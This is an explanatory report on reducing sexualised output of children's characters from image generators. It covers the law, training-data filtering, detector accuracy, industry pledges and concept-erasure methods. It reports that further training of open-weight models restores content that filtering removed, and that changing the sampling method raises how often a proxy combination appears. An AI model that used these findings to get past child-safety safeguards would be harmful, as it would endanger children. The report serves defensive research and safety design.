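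Japan's law against child pornography applies only to material depicting real children, so it doesn't cover manga or anime about invented ones. A 2014 amendment banned simple possession. In January 2020, the Supreme Court of Japan upheld a conviction for computer graphics that the defendant had based on photographs of a real girl. Sexual drawings of invented children can still break the general obscenity law, which bans distributing and selling such material but not keeping it at home.

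European Union law sets a minimum standard that member states can exceed. A 2011 directive requires them to ban sexual images of people who are or appear to be children, as well as "realistic images" of children who don't exist. It leaves states some freedom over realistic images that someone makes and keeps only for private use. Obvious cartoons generally fall outside the minimum. In 2012, for example, Sweden's Supreme Court acquitted a manga translator because nearly all the drawings couldn't be mistaken for real children. In 2024, the European Commission proposed updating the directive to deal explicitly with AI-generated material.

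The same sexual drawing of a cartoon schoolgirl could therefore be illegal to keep at home in London and legal to keep in Tokyo, while in Chicago its legality might depend on a jury's view of obscenity and the outcome of the appeal. These differences make it hard for research teams in several countries to share pictures, or even test results that include examples. They matter less for characters who are clearly adults, such as Mario, or objects, such as Lightning McQueen, because laws on depictions of minors don't normally apply to them, although general obscenity laws still may. Childlike animals are harder to classify because these laws refer to children or persons, and a cartoon bear may not count as either.

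### Who may test a model

Kale and colleagues describe what US law allows different groups to do with photorealistic CSAM. Only law enforcement may generate it. Hotlines that receive reports of abuse may store such material and use it to train detectors, but they may not test whether a generator can produce it. AI developers can use hashes of known images and, in limited cases, train detectors on embeddings of material found on their own services. Police forces might have the authority to run full tests but lack the money or technical skill.

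The legal position is less certain for US testers who use only neutral prompts. Federal offences generally require a person to act knowingly, and someone who asks for an ordinary picture does not intend to get an illegal one. But once a prompt has produced illegal pictures, it becomes harder to call later ones accidental. Federal law also gives a defence against possession charges to people who have fewer than three illegal images and promptly destroy or report them, but a test of 1,100 pictures could easily produce three or more. If the character is a drawn minor, testers also can't be sure in advance which results a jury would find obscene.

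Kale and colleagues say developers have responded by testing harmless substitutes or avoiding this kind of testing. They urge policymakers to let vetted institutions run tests under secure conditions.

In November 2025, the British government took up a version of this idea. It proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can generate child sexual abuse images. The proposal also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Without authorisation, a British tester who generates a realistic abuse image risks committing the offence of making one, whatever the purpose.

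The NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the plan but argued that testing should be compulsory. The plan also mainly covered what models can produce when asked, not how they respond to innocent requests.

### What a harmless substitute can prove

Creţu and colleagues studied whether removing pictures of children from training data prevents misuse. They used images of children wearing glasses as a proxy for abuse images because glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether viewers see the person as a child.

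The researchers acknowledge that this choice has clear limits. Their test covers only pictures with faces. Many of these don't show a body, and any bodies that appear are clothed. They can't check whether a generator handles abuse images differently, because the check would be illegal. A more complex proxy might be closer to the real case, but a small research model trained on limited data might be unable to draw it.

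Results can also depend on how researchers generate the pictures. Kale and colleagues distinguish a model's propensity, how often it produces a combination under ordinary sampling, from its capability, what it can produce when someone tries harder to elicit it. In their experiments with hair colour and glasses, models trained on fairly few pictures of glasses almost never produced the combination under ordinary sampling. With a different sampling procedure, similar models produced it more than a quarter of the time. A low rate for a proxy under ordinary sampling therefore doesn't show that the model can't produce it.

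Proxy tests give stronger evidence when a safeguard fails than when it passes. If a safeguard can't stop a simple combination like a child in glasses, there is good reason to doubt that it would stop a determined person from making something worse. A safeguard that passes may still let the harmful combination through, because the two combinations may depend on different training pictures or because an offender may try more often than the researchers did.

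A proxy has a more basic limitation for associations, because an association is between two particular concepts. A model that combines hair with glasses may well be able to combine many other things. But how often a generator adds a birthday cake to pictures of a cartoon bear can't be used to estimate how often it would sexualise the bear, because different people made the cake pictures and the sexual fan art, and in different numbers.

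A proxy can still show whether the measuring method works. Suppose fans often draw a character in a red scarf that never appears in the official stories. If a generator often adds the scarf when given only the character's name, but rarely when given a generic phrase, then fan content has affected its output and the test can detect that effect. To learn whether sexual fan content has the same effect, researchers would still have to measure sexual output for the franchise itself. In most places, they could lawfully start with the franchise's adult characters.

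## Does filtering the training data remove the link?

Data filtering removes selected material before a model trains on it. If the data contains fewer sexual pictures of a character, innocent requests for that character should produce fewer of them too. But automatic filters miss some of the material they target, and a model may still combine concepts that no longer appear together in the data. Nobody appears to have trained the same model with and without sexual fan content to measure the difference. In the closest experiment, Creţu and colleagues removed pictures of children, which made a harmless test combination harder to produce but did not prevent it.

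### What a developer can remove

The narrowest option is to remove known abuse material by comparing every picture with lists of hashes. IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* recommends the IWF's own list, which holds more than 3 million verified hashes. This step is justified whatever its effect on associations, because a model can sometimes reproduce its training pictures, including pictures of real victims. But it leaves almost all lawful sexual drawings of characters in the data.

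A developer can also remove one of the two concepts that abuse material combines, children or sexual content. With a perfect detector, removing either would also remove abuse images. Removing all sexual content would take out sexual fan art and ordinary pornography, while removing all images of children would leave adult pornography in place. Creţu and colleagues tested removing images of children because "child" is a narrower and clearer concept than "sexually explicit conduct", which even people find hard to define.

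The filter that discards the least data removes only pictures that show children and sexual content together. The model can still learn about children and about adult sexual content from separate pictures, and it may then combine the two through compositional generalisation.

In a franchise like the imaginary cartoon bear's, a filter for sexual content would remove the sexual fan art and keep the birthday cakes. A filter for images of children would probably remove many of the birthday parties but keep the sexual fan art, since the bear isn't a child.

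### GLIDE and Stable Diffusion 2

OpenAI tried a much broader filter in 2021. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) described a text-to-image model with 3.5 billion parameters that could also edit pictures. The team was concerned that this model would make disinformation and deepfakes much easier to produce, so they released only a smaller model trained on data filtered to remove pictures of people. Creţu and colleagues report that the team could not get the smaller model to produce a person at all, in harmful or harmless pictures.

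This is the best historical evidence that removing a concept from the training data can disable it, but a model that can't draw people is useless for most of the pictures people want. The filter also didn't remove every association, since Nichol and colleagues found that the filtered model kept biases from its data and may have amplified them.

Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022, without pictures that scored high on LAION's detector for sexual content. Within weeks it released version 2.1 with a looser filter, explaining that the first one had removed too many pictures of people. Creţu and colleagues report that other researchers later showed the version 2 models could still generate sexually explicit pictures.

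The reason is unclear. The detector may have missed enough sexual pictures for the model to learn from, or the model may have learned to depict nudity from swimwear, paintings and medical pictures. Stability AI did not publish a matching model trained on unfiltered data, so nobody can separate the filter's effect from the other changes between versions.

### A recommendation and what companies did with it

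Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), written with the non-profit All Tech Is Human, recommends that developers of open-source models make "best efforts" not to include images, video or audio of children in datasets that contain adult sexual content. A developer could comply by removing either kind of material. The document also advises that developers should not use any adult sexual content to train models built to make people look younger.

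Thorn expects separation to have a "significant" effect because it should make deliberate misuse harder and make a model less likely to produce abusive content from an innocuous prompt. The second reason is close to the problem of unprompted sexualisation, but the document supports it with research on how models combine simple concepts rather than a measurement of sexual output. Its phrase "depictions/representations of children" could include drawn children, but it wouldn't cover a cartoon bear or a grown-up princess.

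Polgar's *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (2024) lists ten companies that joined the effort in April 2024: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Anthropic, Stability AI, Mistral AI, Metaphysic and Civitai. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, also joined. Their shared pledge is looser than the recommendation because it commits them to "addressing the risk" of having children alongside adult sexual content in training data for images, video and audio, without saying how. Stability AI goes further in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, where it promises to separate the two.

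A year later, *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) collected the companies' accounts of their progress. Of the eight companies whose answers appear in the survey, only Metaphysic described separating sexual content from depictions of children. It reported that its detector for sexual content was about 95% accurate and that estimating people's ages was harder. Metaphysic made visual effects for film studios, which supplied its data and vouched for its legality. People also reviewed every item, so Metaphysic's experience is weak evidence about filtering billions of pictures from the web.

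Google, Meta and OpenAI described removing abuse material from training data, but this still leaves depictions of children and adult pornography in the same dataset unless another filter removes one of them. Mistral AI said it removed all nudity, which is closer to the recommendation. Anthropic had started to apply a general filter for sexual and other unsuitable content to pictures from the web. Neither Mistral AI nor Anthropic made image generators. Civitai and Invoke said they trained no models of their own. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI referred readers to their earlier reports.

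These are the companies' own descriptions, and Thorn did not audit them. Some are very brief, so a company may do more than it said. Still, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) concluded that removing abuse material isn't enough and that more companies need measures against the combination of concepts. It also warned that general filters for adult content can miss signs specific to abuse images.

In a letter to the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) wrote that its scans of public web data had flagged 1,098,047 possible abuse images in 2025. It removed all of them before training and reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. Human reviewers confirmed 4,376 of the flagged images, or about 1 in 250. Amazon withdrew the other reports and says it has since reduced false alarms substantially.

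This mistake would hardly affect a model, because a million pictures are a tiny part of a web-scale dataset. It did burden the people who receive the reports. NCMEC's *The work never stops* says that the 1.1 million reports from Amazon's AI service contained no information anyone could act on. In 2025, the centre also received more than 12,000 other reports of abuse material found in AI training data.

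### How well detectors find children

To remove children from a dataset, a developer must first find them. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automatic methods. Some searched captions for words, some estimated ages from faces, and others asked a language model or a multimodal chatbot whether a child was present. The team compared the results with human labels on two samples of image-caption pairs. One had 10,000 pictures of people from CC3M, a dataset of about 3 million web pictures with cleaned-up captions. The other had 2,000 pictures from LAION-Face, the part of LAION-400M in which software had detected a human face.

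The table gives the method that found the most children for each kind of evidence.

| Dataset | Evidence used | Pictures of children found | Other pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| CC3M | Picture | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| CC3M | Both | 93.9% | 35.0% |
| LAION-Face | Caption | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| LAION-Face | Picture | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| LAION-Face | Both | 92.4% | 13.3% |

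Using both the caption and the picture helps because a caption may mention a child whom the image detector misses. On CC3M, this gave the best result, finding another 6% of the children compared with using the picture alone, but it also more than tripled the false alarms. Only about 35% of the pictures it flagged showed a child.

Even a detector that misses only a small share of pictures leaves many in a web-scale dataset. If a dataset has 2 billion pairs and 7% of them show children, as in CC3M, it contains 140 million pictures of children. If the detector misses 6.1% of those, about 8.5 million would remain after filtering.

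This may be optimistic, because the same detector found only 87.3% of the children in the LAION-Face sample, where captions are messier. At that rate, nearly 18 million pictures of children would remain. False alarms also grow with the dataset. In CC3M, the filter removed 27.2% of all pictures. Removing the same share of 2 billion pairs would discard 544 million, and only about 131 million of those would show a child.

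Creţu and colleagues also stress how long filtering takes. Their best detector for CC3M took 0.17 seconds per pair, so one processor would need more than ten years for 2 billion pairs. This is a serious obstacle for a university, but less so for a large company that can split the work across many processors. The team labelled LAION-Face's 34 million pictures in nine days with eight processors. At that speed, fewer than 500 processors could label 2 billion pairs in nine days.

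### Training with and without the filter

The team then trained image generators on filtered and unfiltered versions of both datasets. Both generators in each pair used the design of the first Stable Diffusion models, with the same starting parameters and the same order of training pictures, so differences in the output should come from the filter. The team tested the proxy combination described earlier, a child wearing glasses.

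People recruited online rated how confident they were that each generated picture showed a child in glasses. Filtering the training data lowered their ratings by 2.4 points on a seven-point scale for CC3M and by 2.1 for LAION-Face.

But someone who can keep trying doesn't need every picture to succeed. If each attempt has a chance r of producing the combination, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

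1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Creţu and colleagues calculated how many attempts it takes for the chance of at least one success to reach 95%. The filtered models needed 7 to 12 attempts, depending on the dataset and the wording of the requests. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of about 23% per picture. The unfiltered models needed only a few attempts fewer.

The filter also made the children look older. Raters put their average age at 7.6 in pictures from the unfiltered CC3M model and at about 15 in pictures from the filtered one. The LAION-Face models showed a similar shift, from 7.4 to about 15. A person who looks 15 is still legally a child. After allowing for differences in style and quality, the gap was at least six years in every test of the filtered models. One plausible explanation is that detectors find toddlers more reliably than teenagers, so more of the remaining pictures show teenagers.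 The filtered model might also produce children by altering its representation of adults to look younger.

Creţu and colleagues expect the effect to be smaller in commercial models, which train on far more pictures. They base this partly on the filtered LAION-Face model, which had the larger dataset and needed fewer attempts than the filtered CC3M model. That comparison is weak evidence about the effect of dataset size, because LAION-Face also consists entirely of pictures with faces, and the filter worked less well on it. The team estimates that about 519,000 pictures of children remained in LAION-Face after filtering, compared with about 9,800 in CC3M.

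Like most developers of such systems, the team in the experiment trained only the denoising network from scratch and reused the text encoder from Stable Diffusion, which had learned from CLIP's unfiltered captions. A developer who filters the denoising network's data but reuses an old text encoder therefore keeps whatever links that encoder has learned between names and other concepts.

### Later training can undo the protection

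Users of an open-weight model can train it further, and Creţu and colleagues found that this restored almost all of what the filter had removed. After further training, the filtered LAION-Face model needed no more attempts than the unfiltered one, and the filtered CC3M model needed only one more. The children still looked about three years older than those from the unfiltered models, but that gap was less than half what it had been before the further training.

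A better detector might not help here. To find out what a perfect filter could achieve, the team tested Sprigatito, a green cat-like Pokémon from a game released in November 2022, after the version of Stable Diffusion they used had been trained. The training data therefore contained no pictures of the character from the finished game, as if a perfect filter had removed them all.

The unaltered model failed to draw Sprigatito from its name or from any of 20 descriptions, each tried five times. After further training, 87 of 100 pictures showed the character wearing glasses. The count was 85 with a scrambled name, which was used in case the Spanish word for "kitten" inside "Sprigatito" was helping the model.

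This is direct evidence about a franchise character, but it concerns glasses rather than sexual content. It suggests that complete removal can work when people use the model as released, because ordinary requests may fail to produce a character if the model has never seen it or anything closely resembling it. It also suggests that removal doesn't stop someone who is willing to alter the model.

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering children out of the training data gives closed models limited protection and open-weight models none. This is fair when an adversary alters the model, but too harsh when a parent downloads an open-weight model and asks for a party picture, because the unaltered model keeps whatever benefit the filter gave it.

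### What else a filter removes

Pictures of children also show other things. Creţu and colleagues tested three related requests, "playground", "mother" and "woman", with 50 pictures for each model. The results were mixed:

- The filtered LAION-Face model was worse at drawing playgrounds. The CC3M model was not, probably because many pictures in CC3M contain no people, so it kept enough empty playgrounds to learn from.
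- Both filtered models could still draw mothers, and in some cases did so more reliably. But the mothers looked older than those from the unfiltered models.
- Women and mothers from the filtered LAION-Face model more often looked like paintings or other artwork instead of photographs.

A standard measure of overall picture quality barely changed in most comparisons, so a developer relying on it alone would miss these effects. False alarms didn't fully explain the effects. When the team used filters with fewer false alarms, some problems disappeared with LAION-Face, but new ones appeared with CC3M, including fewer recognisable playgrounds. Larger datasets would probably keep enough pictures of playgrounds for a model to learn from, but they might still give it a distorted idea of mothers, because a filter removes pictures of young mothers with their children more often than pictures of older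 women on their own.

Filters can also remove some groups' pictures more often than others'. Hong and colleagues found that CommonPool's CLIP similarity filter discarded data related to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates. It was also more likely to keep material related to Western countries than material related to the rest of the world. Some of the groups it removed most often were already rare in the collection, so the filter widened an existing gap.

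That filter was meant to select captions that match their pictures, not to remove sexual content, so the figures don't measure what a safety filter would do. But there are reasons to expect a similar problem. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the word blocklist used to build the text dataset C4 removed mentions of marginalised groups more often than other text. A list of sexual words can easily remove a health page or an article about gay history. Thorn warns of a more worrying error, in which a filter leaves in images it should remove. A detector may find abuse images of light-skinned children more reliably than those of dark-skinned children, and the images it misses would remain in the training data.

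### Applying the filters to fan content

A filter designed to detect children is poorly suited to children's franchises. A drawn character has a definite age only if its story gives one, and age means even less for a character such as a talking car. Many animation styles give adults large eyes and small chins. Fans also draw young characters as adults, and the caption may not say so. An age estimator can produce a number for a drawn face, but there may be no true age to compare it with.

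Deleting every picture whose caption contains the franchise's name avoids the problem of age, but it removes far too many harmless pictures. In the earlier example, 2,000 of the imaginary franchise's 40,000 captions belong to explicit pictures, so the filter would also delete 38,000 harmless ones. For a character called Anna or Snow White, it would also delete pictures of ordinary people called Anna and of white snow, unless it could distinguish them from pictures of the character.

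Filtering by name would also miss some images, because some fan art and many photographs of costumes and toys don't name the character in their captions. A model trained without Mario's name might still learn what he looks like from pictures captioned with the generic words that He and colleagues used to generate him. Sprigatito was absent from the training data because the finished character didn't exist yet, but a filter is unlikely to remove every image of a character that appears on merchandise all over the world.

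Removing all sexual pictures looks more promising because it doesn't depend on the character's age or species. If a filter caught 90% of the explicit pictures in the imaginary dataset, it would leave the franchise with 200 among 38,200 pairs, and the explicit rate would fall from 5% to about 0.5%. If the model produced explicit pictures at the same rate as its data, a parent's risk of getting one would fall almost tenfold.

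But the rate in the whole dataset would also fall, from 1% to about 0.1%. The franchise's rate would still be about five times as high, so the PMI would hardly change. The filter would make explicit output much rarer without weakening the name's relative association with it.

The result could be worse if the detector were less reliable on drawings than on photographs. If it caught only 60% of the franchise's explicit pictures but still caught 90% overall, 800 explicit pictures would remain among the franchise's 38,800 pairs. That rate of 2.1% would be about 20 times the general rate, up from five times before filtering. The parent's risk would still fall by more than half, but the association measured by PMI would grow. These numbers are invented, but a developer could test for the problem by separately measuring how often the detector misses explicit fan art.

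A developer could instead remove only sexual pictures of franchise characters. This would preserve the most data, but it needs one detector for the characters and another for sexual content. If each catches 90% of its targets and their errors are independent, together they catch 81%. The filter would then miss 19% of sexual pictures of the characters, nearly twice the 10% missed by a filter that removed all sexual content. The model would also still train on many sexual pictures of other people and characters, and it might combine these with what it learned about the franchise.

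### Filtering as one layer among several

The evidence supports using data filtering alongside other safeguards, but not relying on it alone. Even a modest drop in the success rate can matter when another safeguard follows. Suppose a filtered model produces an unwanted combination in 23% of attempts, as in the slowest of the tests with glasses. If a separate check then blocked nine out of ten of those pictures, the rate would fall to 2.3%, and a user would need about 129 attempts instead of 12 for a 95% chance of success. A company that runs its own service could notice someone trying that often.

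This assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. They might not, because a picture that is hard to recognise as sexual could get past both the training-data filter and the output check. Creţu and colleagues did not test combinations of safeguards and call for research on them. They also caution that needing many attempts may not deter people who are determined to make abuse material and have plenty of time.

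Organizations are starting to develop an industry-wide approach of this kind. According to Thorn, a working group of the engineering standards body IEEE voted in September 2025 to put a draft child-safety practice for AI to a ballot. In December, Thorn (2025) announced a protocol, written with the UK AI Security Institute, that covers training, release, hosting and moderation.

For children's franchises, the strongest reason to remove sexual pictures from the training data is to protect people who make innocent requests. These people don't search for weaknesses or alter the model, so objections about determined adversaries mostly don't apply. Filtering also still has an effect when someone runs an open-weight model without a hosted service's safeguards. The main drawback is that the filter may also remove harmless art, health material and pictures of some groups of people, but a developer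 can measure that loss before training.

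## Can a trained model be made to forget the link?

Concept erasure changes a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. A developer can often apply it within minutes, without going back to the billions of image-caption pairs used in training. Tests on early versions of Stable Diffusion show that it can make nudity much rarer. Breaking a link between two concepts is harder, because the model must still produce each concept separately but not the two together. A few studies since 2025 have done this with harmless pairs, such as dogs and a cartoon style, but none appears to have tried it with a children's franchise and sexual content.

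### Steering the denoising prediction away

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a 2023 method that later researchers often use for comparison, retrains the denoising network. It needs the concept's name but no pictures. A frozen copy of the original network predicts the noise in a picture twice, once with the name as the prompt and once with no text. The difference between the predictions is the direction in which the name pushes the picture, and ESD trains the new network to go the opposite way. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Receler*, write the training target as

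target = ε(x) − η [ ε(x, c) − ε(x) ]

where x is the noisy picture, c is the concept's name, ε(x, c) and ε(x) are the frozen network's predictions with and without the name, and η sets the strength. The loss is the squared difference between this target and the new network's prediction for the name. Suppose one number in the prediction is 0.2 without text and 0.5 with the name. The name adds 0.3, so with η at 1 the target is 0.2 − 0.3, or −0.1.

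The same aim can be written as a change in probabilities, as Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, do:

P_new(picture) ∝ P_old(picture) / P_old(concept | picture)^η

If the old model makes two pictures equally often, and the chance of showing the concept is 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second, ESD would ideally make the second nine times as likely as the first when η is 1. In practice, ESD trains on the concept's name, so any effect on prompts that don't contain the name is a by-product.

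### Editing the layers that read the prompt

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) solves an equation instead of retraining the network. The network's cross-attention layers multiply the embedding of each word by matrices. UCE replaces these matrices so that the erased word has the effect of some other text, which can be empty. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the quantity that each new matrix W should make as small as possible:

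Σ_E |W cᵢ − W₀ cᵢ*|² + λ₁ Σ_P |W cⱼ − W₀ cⱼ|² + λ₂ |W − W₀|²

W₀ is the original matrix, E is the list of concepts to erase, cᵢ* is the replacement for cᵢ, and P is a list of concepts to protect. The first sum moves erased words to their replacements, the second keeps protected words where they were, and the last term discourages any change at all. The exact solution is

W = W₀ (Σ_E cᵢ* cᵢᵀ + λ₁ Σ_P cⱼ cⱼᵀ + λ₂ I) (Σ_E cᵢ cᵢᵀ + λ₁ Σ_P cⱼ cⱼᵀ + λ₂ I)⁻¹

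A simple case makes this easier to read. Suppose there is one erased word c, nothing on the protected list, every embedding has length 1, and λ₂ is 0.1, the value Gong and colleagues used. For any word d whose cosine similarity to c is s, the solution becomes

W d = W₀ [ d + (s / 1.1)(c* − c) ]

The erased word itself has a similarity s of 1, so the output is 91% replacement and 9% original. A word with a similarity of 0.5 moves about half as far, even though the developer didn't target it. A word with a similarity of 0 doesn't move at all, so a description of the concept in unrelated words has the same effect as before. The protected list can reduce the damage to related words, but only those the developer thinks to include. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that similarity between text embeddings strongly predicts which other concepts get worse, as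 this algebra implies.

Gong and colleagues found that a model edited with UCE can still partly produce the erased concept. Their own method, Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure (RECE), calculates which embedding now has the erased word's old effect, removes that embedding with UCE's formula, and repeats both steps. Erasing a large embedding damaged unrelated pictures, so RECE adds a penalty that keeps the calculated one small. The procedure takes about three seconds.

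### How much nudity the edits remove

The usual test is I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts from real users that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. Gong and colleagues made one picture per prompt with each version of the model and counted exposed body parts with an automatic detector. To test image quality, they used 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs. The CLIP score measures how well pictures match their captions, and the Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much a set of pictures differs from the original model's, with 0 meaning no difference.

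| Model | Body parts detected | Without feet, bellies and armpits | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 646 | 304 | 31.33 | – |
| Version 1.4 with UCE | 186 | 75 | 31.26 | 1.82 |
| Version 1.4 with ESD | 121 | 33 | 30.45 | 3.73 |
| Version 1.4 with RECE | 66 | 18 | 30.95 | 2.82 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 485 | 191 | – | – |

The total detection counts are a poor guide to explicit content, because over half of the original model's detections were feet, bellies and armpits. The improvement is larger without those, with RECE removing 94% of the remaining detections. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was trained on filtered data, had only 37% fewer of these detections than version 1.4. The two versions differ in more than the filter, but the difference between the two reductions suggests that erasure can remove much of what an imperfect filter leaves.

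Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *VisualErase* that the detector often wrongly flagged censored or non-explicit pictures, and they used a different classifier for their own tests.

### Erasure guided by pictures

Erasing more words doesn't solve the problem of descriptions. When Li and colleagues gave ESD a longer list of words for nudity, the benefit soon levelled off while image quality got worse. They also compared CLIP embeddings and found that pictures in which nudity had survived erasure were much closer to other nude pictures than to the word for nudity.

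Their method, Co-Erasing, therefore has the original model generate pictures of the unwanted concept, then uses those pictures and the word together as c in ESD's formula. A picture of a church, for example, may also show trees, so another step uses the word to pick out the features that belong to the church.

In the paper's opening example, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced an explicit picture in response to a harmless request for a painting of a *Star Wars* character, an adult senator. The model sexualised a franchise character unprompted, but this is one picture that the researchers selected, from a franchise with an audience of both children and adults. They did not report how often this happened or what a request for a made-up senator from no franchise would have produced.

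Using pictures to erase a concept can also damage other concepts. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) reports that Co-Erasing scored 30% on a measure of how well other concepts survive, compared with 60% for ESD and 92% for the paper's own way of combining text and pictures. Its experiments cover Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0.

VisualErase, from October 2026, uses pairs of pictures. One shows the concept, and an edited copy lacks it but keeps everything else. For nudity, Xiang and colleagues used 109 pairs in which the copy added clothes to the same person in the same pose and scene. Training starts from a noisy version of the first picture and teaches the network to arrive at the second. The noise it should predict is

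target = (z_noisy − α z_copy) / σ

where z_noisy is the noisy first picture, z_copy is the clean edited copy, and α and σ are the shares of picture and noise at that step. If α is 0.8, σ is 0.6, and one number is 1.1 in the noisy picture and 0.4 in the copy, the target is (1.1 − 0.32) / 0.6, or 1.3. Removing that much noise leaves exactly the copy's number.

The program trains the network towards this target both with the prompt and with no text, so the change doesn't depend entirely on particular words. When the team erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of pictures that a classifier recognised as his fell from 76% to zero, while the CLIP score on COCO captions fell only from 26.6 to 26.5.

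Both picture-based methods need example pictures of what they remove. To remove nudity in general, a developer can use pictures of adults. To remove sexualised pictures of a particular character, the developer would need sexualised pictures of that character, and if the character is a minor, making or keeping them is illegal in many countries.

### Choosing what to erase

If the name of the imaginary cartoon bear sometimes leads to explicit pictures, the simplest remedy is to erase the bear from the model. *GrOCE* (2025) illustrates this with the Minions in Stable Diffusion 3.0, starting from an innocent request for the characters. The result might satisfy a film studio worried about copyright, but it would not help a parent who wants the character on a party invitation. In the earlier example, 95% of the captions that named the franchise accompanied pictures that were not explicit. The character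 might also still appear when someone describes it without naming it.

Erasing nudity from an image model protects a parent who asks for a picture of any children's character, and the model can still draw the character. But a model that can't draw an unclothed body is also less useful for life drawing, classical sculpture, anatomy or a leaflet on skin disease. The standard quality test can't detect this loss because it uses COCO captions, which contain no nudity. A developer would have to test art and medical prompts separately.

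Nudity is also hard to define. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) argue in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* that it is more abstract than an object or a painting style, because it emerges from cues such as posture and the amount of visible skin. They used 931 of the I2P prompts to test an earlier method that edits an early layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder. It cut the share of pictures with nudity from 25% to 7%. A stronger variant cut it to under 1%, but the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 0.31 to 0.19, meaning the pictures no longer matched their captions well.

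Even if nudity were completely erased from a model, the model could still produce sexualised pictures of clothed characters. Erasing a broader concept, such as all suggestive poses, would prevent more of these pictures but would also affect pictures of dancers, swimmers and gymnasts.

The narrowest option is to erase only the combination of the character and sexual content. If this works, the model can still draw a bear character at a party and a nude in a life class, but not a sexualised version of the bear.

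### Erasing only the combination

In *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) were, as far as they knew, the first to define the task of erasing a set of concepts that appear together. The aim is to make pictures with the combination's theme much rarer while leaving the model almost as good at everything else. One of their examples is a child with wine, which are harmless separately but together show underage drinking.

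Their method, CoGFD, starts by asking a language model for other combinations with the same theme, such as a teenager with a cocktail. A second copy of the language model checks the list. CoGFD then retrains Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers to reduce

L = α exp(−D(m)) + (1 − α) exp( D(c₁) + … + D(cₖ) )

Here m is the text for the combination, and c₁ to cₖ are the texts for its parts. D measures how much the new model's noise predictions for a text differ from the original model's. The loss falls as this difference grows for the combination and rises as it grows for the parts.

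The team set α to 0.1, which gives a loss of 1 before any change. If D reaches 2 for the combination and totals 0.05 for the parts, the loss falls to 0.96. If D also totals 2 for the parts, the loss rises to 6.7. The formula therefore heavily penalizes forgetting a combination by forgetting one of its parts.

CoGFD applies the loss only to the early denoising steps, when the main shapes appear. In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, this lowered the CLIP score for erased combinations from 33.1 to 22.4, while the score for their parts fell only from 31.4 to 29.8. Applying the loss to the last quarter of the steps instead lowered the score for the combinations only to 31.0.

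The main comparison uses UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 20 objects in 50 painting styles. Nie and colleagues erased 100 object-style combinations, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They continued each erasure until a classifier could recognise neither the object nor the style in pictures of the target. They then checked whether the model could still draw the same object in other styles, and other objects in the same style. SalUn, one of the methods they compared, retrains only the parameters that matter most for the target.

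| Method | Object recognised in other styles | Style recognised with other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| CoGFD | 93.7% | 92.2% |
| SalUn | 91.6% | 42.8% |
| UCE | 87.3% | 73.1% |
| ESD | 47.5% | 41.1% |

ESD and SalUn removed the combination largely by damaging the style, and ESD damaged the object as well. After the team erased cats in a sketch style, for example, models edited with the older methods could no longer produce sketches, while the model edited with CoGFD could still produce sketches and cats separately. CoGFD also largely preserved general image quality. On COCO captions, its FID against real photographs rose from 14.6 to 14.9, compared with 15.2 for ESD and 15.7 for UCE.

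Other examples are closer to the subject but are reported without rates. After the team erased the combination of a child and flowers, the model could still draw each of them. After they erased a mouse in Disney's style, the model's mice no longer looked like Mickey Mouse. For ten harmful themes, including underage drinking, they trained on one wording and had people check 495 pictures made from 99 other wordings. CoGFD produced the fewest inappropriate pictures for every theme.

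A later method, described in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026), does better on the same benchmark. It trains a sparse autoencoder to split the model's internal numbers into features. Labelled examples are used to make each combination of object and style activate its own features, even when two combinations share an object or a style. To erase dogs in a cartoon style, the method suppresses the features for that combination while the model generates the picture.

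With Stable Diffusion 1.5, this removed 94% of the target combinations and kept the style in 93% of related pictures and the object in 92%. It averaged 94.5% over all four measures, compared with 65.7% for SalUn, the next best. ESD removed 91% of the targets but kept the style in only 5% of related pictures and the object in 15%. Nie and colleagues reported much better figures for ESD on the same benchmark, so the results depend on how researchers set up a method. Kim and colleagues did not test CoGFD.

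In a separate test with the I2P prompts, Kim and colleagues suppressed nudity for one sex while largely keeping it for the other. This is the closest published result to removing sexual content for only one kind of subject, and it makes doing the same for a single character more plausible. But men and women appear in enormous numbers of training pictures, and a little-known character may appear in too few to separate its features.

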